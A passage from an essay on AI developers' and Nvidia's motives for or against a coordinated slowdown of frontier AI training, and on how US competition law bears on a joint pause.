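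The developers' motives deserve the same suspicion, because a joint slowdown could benefit the company in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it down. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* describes Amodei's earlier proposals as regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

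Anthropic's own delay is better evidence of sincerity, because its rivals did not have to match it. The company also announced it only eleven days after its shares began trading, when disappointed investors could easily sell. But the delay was short and may have improved Anthropic's reputation with customers and regulators.

A few kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations in Nvidia's case:

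- *Its response to a slowdown that sells as many chips.* Suppose developers slowed their most advanced training but used the same amount of computing for tests. If Nvidia dropped its opposition, lost sales were probably the main reason for it. If it still objected, disagreement about the risk would be more likely.
- *Its conduct after another escape.* A company that believes uncontained laboratories should shut would at least delay a shipment to one.
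- *Internal documents.* Memos written before the dispute might show whether Nvidia's managers discussed the danger or only the lost orders.
- *The next chief executive.* Nvidia's commercial interest is the same as before, but the person in charge is not. If Kress or a permanent successor supported a slowdown, Huang's own convictions would look more important in retrospect.

Commercial interest explains the pattern a little better on the evidence so far, mainly because it predicts which precautions Huang would accept. It does not explain why he went from saying that companies should pace themselves to saying "as fast as we can", since Nvidia's interests had hardly changed in between. Politics might explain the change, because Trump had publicly dismissed the danger and Nvidia needed his administration's permission to export its best chips. Huang could also have believed everything he said,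 since people often find it easy to believe what is good for their business.

### Competition law and a joint slowdown

Developers that agree to slow down together may break American competition law. When rivals jointly limit what they produce, their customers usually wait longer or pay more, and courts judge such agreements mainly by their effect on competition. A safety motive is not necessarily a defence, and the Supreme Court rejected one offered by an engineering society in 1978. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

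Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An article in Lawfare cites this offer and argues that the antitrust problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Even making the offer carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of coupon booklets, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to invite a competitor to stop fighting on price. A safety pause is very different from a truce on prices, but in both cases a company invites its competitors to join it in holding back.

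Huang was unimpressed, telling Klein he had not before seen the heads of companies want exemptions from competition or liability law in order to slow down. His suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption meant for safety could also let the largest developers delay cheaper products or keep newcomers out. A company can already slow down alone without an exemption, but the developers want one because they think slowing down alone would let a rival take the lead.

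Companies can cooperate in many useful ways without agreeing on pace. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, share warnings with each other. Another article in Lawfare argues that fear of an investigation may deter even this kind of cooperation. Anthropic has asked regulators to say what they would allow, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Clear guidance would be an easy improvement, but it could not make a reluctant company take part.

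A law that set the pace would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement have not conspired with each other. Informal encouragement from officials would protect them much less. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for a scheme to support prices, although the companies said the government had known about it and gone along with it. This is a good reason for developers to seek legislation, as Amodei did in November, instead of a private agreement that a politician has informally approved.

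A law would also deal with an objection Nvidia could raise. If developers agreed to train fewer large models, they might also buy fewer chips, and Nvidia could argue that its biggest customers had formed a buyers' cartel. The argument might fail in court, but the risk that a supplier they can't easily replace might sue them would give developers another reason not to act without the government.
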